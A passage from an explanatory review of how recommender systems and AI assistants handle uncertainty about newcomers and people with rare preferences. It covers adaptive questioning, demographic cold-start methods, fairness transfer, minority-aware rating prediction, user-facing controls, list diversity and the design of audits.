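| Tell a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) to ask questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
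| Train the same model by trial and error | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Adaptive questioning | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The model trained by trial and error needed 2.5 times as many questions as adaptive questioning to reach the same score in math, and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, it scored lower after 15 questions than adaptive questioning did after one question. It tended to ask everyone the same questions. In one medical example, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and none of the questions concerned anything those users cared about.

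Asking users questions helped surprisingly little. Adaptive questioning averaged 80.8 across the four subjects, compared with 75.5 for assuming average preferences, a gain of about one point per question. Asking badly was much worse than not asking. Carefully chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and a full profile, only slightly more than the 21% closed by random questions. Most of the benefit came from the learned links, which the system also used with random questions.

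A language model played the users, and it answered briefly and consistently, while real people may contradict themselves or not know what they want. The test also left out preferences that fewer than three users had, so it can't show how well the method serves people with the rarest preferences. Those people may also combine preferences in unusual ways. In the example above, one in ten users who ask for humor are formal, and the system would wrongly predict that most of these formal users want everyday examples.

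Newcomers spend time answering questions that the assistant doesn't need to ask users it already models well. They may have to answer again for each new kind of task, because someone can want rigorous proofs in math and intuitive explanations in biology. In an assistance game, the assistant would ask only when the expected improvement was worth the user's time.

### Starting from demographics

A system can avoid asking newcomers most questions by assuming that they want what similar people want. *A Scalable Recommendation Engine for New Users and Items* (Xu, Deng and Mela, 2022) describes a system that starts with an estimate based on the person's demographics. It then refines the estimate with an upper confidence bound bandit, an algorithm that learns by sometimes trying items whose appeal is uncertain. As the person makes choices, the system gives more weight to those choices and less to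 demographics.

The researchers tested this on a mock online grocery with 3,542 real products. In the main phase, 847 participants filled in a survey and then shopped once a week for three weeks with an imaginary budget of $75. The first page of each category showed 100 products. These are the shares of those products that people bought:

| Version | Bought from the first page |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.91% |
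| Without exploration | 3.63% |
| Without demographics or product attributes | 3.29% |
| Exploration without summarizing the data as a few numbers per user and product | 2.32% |

With the full method, each page showed about 3.9 products that people bought, compared with 3.3 for the version that started with no information about them. Total spending hardly differed among the four versions, partly because the full method recommended cheaper products. Cheaper recommendations are good for shoppers but give a store less reason to adopt the method.

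Exploration clearly helped only with produce, where the version without it sold 12% less from the first page. With beverages, the version without exploration sold 11% more, although this may be due to chance. Trying uncertain items takes up places on the page, and the system learns little from it if demographics already predict what people drink.

The main evidence on people with niche preferences is Xu's own description in *Cracking the Cold Start Problem*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic. Xu said that starting estimates are less accurate for these users because few people like them are in the data, so exploration helps them a lot and narrows the gap between them and the majority. She gave no figures, so we don't know how much of the gap remains. She also warned that people who see irrelevant suggestions for a while will leave, which limits how long a system can explore.

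Demographic estimates can also become stereotypes. Suppose customers rate tofu 5 out of 10 on average, men over 60 rate it 2, and a new customer, a 65-year-old man, would rate it 8. The system gives its starting estimate the weight of four ratings. If it starts from the average for all customers, its estimate reaches 6.5 after he rates four similar products 8. If it starts from the average for his group, he has to rate 12 such products 8 to reach the same estimate. But an older man who dislikes tofu gets a good estimate immediately from the group average.

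Exploration may not solve this problem. In Xu and colleagues' formulas, demographic information lowers the system's uncertainty about a person whether or not that person is typical of the group, and the margin for exploration shrinks with the uncertainty. A precise stereotype can therefore produce a low estimate for tofu and also make the system less likely to test that estimate.

The method also reduces users' privacy. The survey produced 119 variables, including age, ethnicity, religion, income, height and weight. Xu and colleagues note that companies often buy demographic data from outside vendors, in which case a customer may not know what data the first recommendations are based on.

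Simulated people could reduce the need for such data. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on a week of invented daily activities for each of 1,000 characters, whose demographics roughly matched the census. The assistant offers reminders and other help without being asked. It then adapts to its real user on that person's device, so it doesn't have to send feedback to the company. In a study, 34 participants preferred the personalized version more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted.

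However, a language model generated the characters' behavior, and such models tend to write caricatures. A simulated autistic user might turn down every party, for example. The assistant could then start with the same stereotypes that appeared in the autism audit, even though no one had collected data on a real autistic person.

### Carrying fairness over to new users

Some researchers want to keep traits such as gender out of recommendations, which conflicts with using demographics as a starting point. *Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) extends this form of fairness from established users to new ones. It first trains a recommender on established users while a second program predicts each user's gender from the numbers that describe their tastes. Training adjusts those numbers until the second program can no longer predict gender well but the recommendations are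 still useful.

The method then creates numbers for new users. Another program tries to tell these numbers apart from those of established users, and training makes the two sets as hard to distinguish as possible. If the new users have made a few choices, the method uses those too.

For new MovieLens users who had made a few choices, one standard model let a classifier guess gender with a score of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing at random and 1 is perfect. The new method lowered this to 0.55. It also ranked a film the user had chosen in the top ten of 101 candidates 62% of the time, against 61% for the standard model. On Last.fm data, the method lowered the gender score of a neural network from 0.62 to 0.53 and raised the share of top-ten hits from 44% to 51%. So making gender harder to guess didn't make these recommendations less accurate, probably because the new users also benefited from what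 the system had learned about established ones.

The results for people with no history are less meaningful, because the method built their profiles from random numbers. Their lists couldn't reflect an individual's tastes or reveal her gender, so the gender score on MovieLens fell to exactly 0.5. The method still ranked the right film in the top ten 54% of the time.

Hiding gender also doesn't guarantee equal options. If women's favorite films are rarer in the data, a system could hide gender perfectly and still offer women fewer films they want. Making newcomers' profiles resemble those of established users could even hurt newcomers whose tastes are new to the service.

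### Training for unusual users

Asking users more questions won't fix poor fit if the system can't represent their answers. One remedy is to train separate models for different kinds of users. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) does this with 1,300 emotional support conversations in which people seeking help regularly rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5. "Minority" here means people who were hard to satisfy, defined as those who gave a 4 or 5 no more than 60% of the time. They accounted for 18.6% of the conversations.

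The method starts with two copies of a language model. It assigns each user to the copy that better predicts their conversations, trains each copy on its own users, and repeats the process. The aim is to predict whether a user will give a high or low rating. The table shows the results for one version of Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms:

| Prediction | One model | Two models |
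|---|---|---|
| Low ratings from minority users | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| High ratings from minority users | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Low ratings from majority users | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| High ratings from majority users | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The overall score for minority users rose from 0.37 to 0.70. But each copy seems to have learned to predict its own group's usual rating. Always predicting a low rating for the minority would score roughly 0.75 on their low ratings but miss every high one. The system almost stopped detecting dissatisfaction among people who were usually satisfied. It still did poorly for a few small subgroups within the minority.

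These figures are probably too favorable, because Fu and colleagues chose which round of training to report by its score on the same conversations. They then used the two copies to guide a single model's training. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the score for low ratings from 0.22 to 0.36 in one version but slightly lowered it in another.

With better predictions, an assistant that expected a low rating could try reassurance before giving more advice. Minority users gave high ratings to 44% of messages that focused on emotions, such as reassurance, but to only 33% of those that asked questions or offered information and suggestions. Fu and colleagues didn't test this approach, since their system predicts ratings and doesn't write replies.

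Another remedy is to give unusual users more weight in training. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* proposes this for very active users who like unpopular items. In the earlier example, a small model ignored the ten silent-film fans because doing so caused only 100 errors, compared with 900 for ignoring the 90 comedy fans. If each silent-film fan counts ten times, ignoring them counts as 1,000 errors, so the model learns the silent films instead. The ten fans then get good lists, but the 90 comedy fans no longer do.

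That is an extreme case, since a slightly larger model could serve both groups. Extra weight therefore helps most when the model has enough capacity but training neglects the minority. It works only if the service already has some users with the rare taste.

### Seeing and correcting an inferred trait

A misread user needs to know what the system has inferred. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the chatbot's internal model of the user. Each trait starts as "unknown" and changes as the conversation continues. In a user study, the researchers compared an ordinary chat window, one with the panel, and one that also let people change what the chatbot had inferred.

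The study found that the system often got women's gender and education wrong. The panel would let them see these errors, but they would also have more to correct than people the system models better. Suppose the system infers three traits, and each is right 80% of the time for one person and 60% for another. If the errors are independent, the first person has something to correct in 49% of chats and the second in 78%.

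Correcting a system's information about a user would probably help, since GPT-5.6 Terra chose a suitable reply language more often when Jang and colleagues told it which languages the user spoke well. But even then it chose an unsuitable one more than a fifth of the time, so correcting the information doesn't ensure that the system will use it well.

Switching a trait off can help when the trait makes the system's answers worse. The less educated Iranian user in the exam-question test, for example, would have got better answers from Claude 3 Opus with no personalization. But it also removes useful tailoring. Some autistic people liked the more specific steps they got after disclosing autism, and with that trait switched off they would have to ask for those steps separately.

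Recommenders could let users edit their old ratings, which helped users with long histories reach more films in tests by Dean and colleagues. Few people will search through hundreds of old ratings, though, so a button that removes a whole genre from the history might be more practical. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when they are relying on inferences and let users correct those inferences.

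### More varied lists

A company can also change the recommendation lists directly, but increasing variety across the whole service can leave some users worse off. Using data on about 1,000 people and 1,700 films, Leonhardt and colleagues tested two ways to recommend more of the catalog. Both increased variety, but some users lost more of their top five predicted films than others did.

One method picks five films at random from a longer list of each person's top predictions. If that list has ten films, people keep an average of 2.5 of their top five, down from all five before the change. About 10% of users keep four or five, and another 10% keep one or none.

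The other method replaces popular films with films that nobody has been offered yet, as long as their predicted scores are high enough. It produced the large rises in variety and disparity reported earlier. A film counts toward variety as soon as one person is offered it, so the method can raise variety without spreading the replacements evenly. If 100 people all have the same five hits, the company can add five new films by giving all five to one person and leaving the other 99 lists unchanged.

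When the researchers compared predicted scores instead of counting top films, disparity rose only from 0.01% to 3.6%, because the replacements had scores close to those of the films they replaced. But predicted scores can understate what newcomers lose, as in the earlier example of exposure rules. If the method selects the replacements that reduce predicted scores least, newcomers could get most of the experimental films.

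The best-item rule avoids some of this, because it adds variety only when that is likely to help the person. Making lists longer would also protect people's top films, but longer lists take more time to read. If each title has a 40% chance of appealing to a well-modeled viewer, a list of four has an 87% chance of including at least one he wants. If the chance is only 10% for a newcomer, she needs a list of about 20 titles to do as well, which is five times as many to read.

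### What an audit would measure

To find out whether uncertainty narrows choice, an audit would have to record how unsure the system was about a person, what it offered, and what that person would have chosen from a wider selection. Most studies so far lack at least one of these.

Auditors could record how spread out a recommender's predictions are for each user. They should also check whether its predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right, separately for newcomers, people with rare tastes and people whose tastes it may have modeled incorrectly.

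Language models are harder to audit because they usually give an answer without probabilities. Auditors could repeat a request and see how much the answers vary. But Gan and Dong's test showed that some of that variation is unrelated to the user.

The record of the option set should include refusals, items that a filter removed, and anything the user could have reached by searching or changing a rating. It should also include people who got an empty list or left the service. Otherwise, a system could improve its results by rejecting the people it serves worst.

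The hardest part to measure is what a person would have chosen. Auditors could show each participant 40 titles without saying where they came from. Ten would be the system's recommendations, and the rest would come from other sources, including random picks and the favorites of people with rare tastes. Suppose a longtime user and a newcomer each choose eight titles. If six of the longtime user's choices came from the system but only two of the newcomer's did, the system missed two titles the longtime user wanted and six the newcomer wanted. Leonhardt and colleagues' disparity measure would be more useful if it used these choices instead of the system's own top predictions.

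This test takes participants' time, and some of the titles will be irrelevant to them. Participants may overlook unfamiliar films they would have enjoyed, so auditors should ask some participants again after they have watched a few of these films. Comparing results for disabled people or dialect speakers requires sensitive information, which participants should be able to withhold from the company.

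Together, the measurements would help separate the possible causes:

| System's uncertainty | Wanted options offered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Few | Too little data, or a rule that handles uncertainty badly |
| Low | Few | A misreading, poor fit, or a system that can't produce what the person wants |
| High | Many | A rule that handles uncertainty well, or a person with common tastes |

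People the system is unsure about may also differ from others in ways that affect their options. To help separate these effects, a randomized experiment could hide part of some users' histories, as Alibaba's did, and record how much the system's uncertainty rises. Another group could keep the same predictions but get a different rule for choosing the list. If hiding data reduces the number of options users want and changing the rule restores most of them, the company could help newcomers without collecting more data about them.
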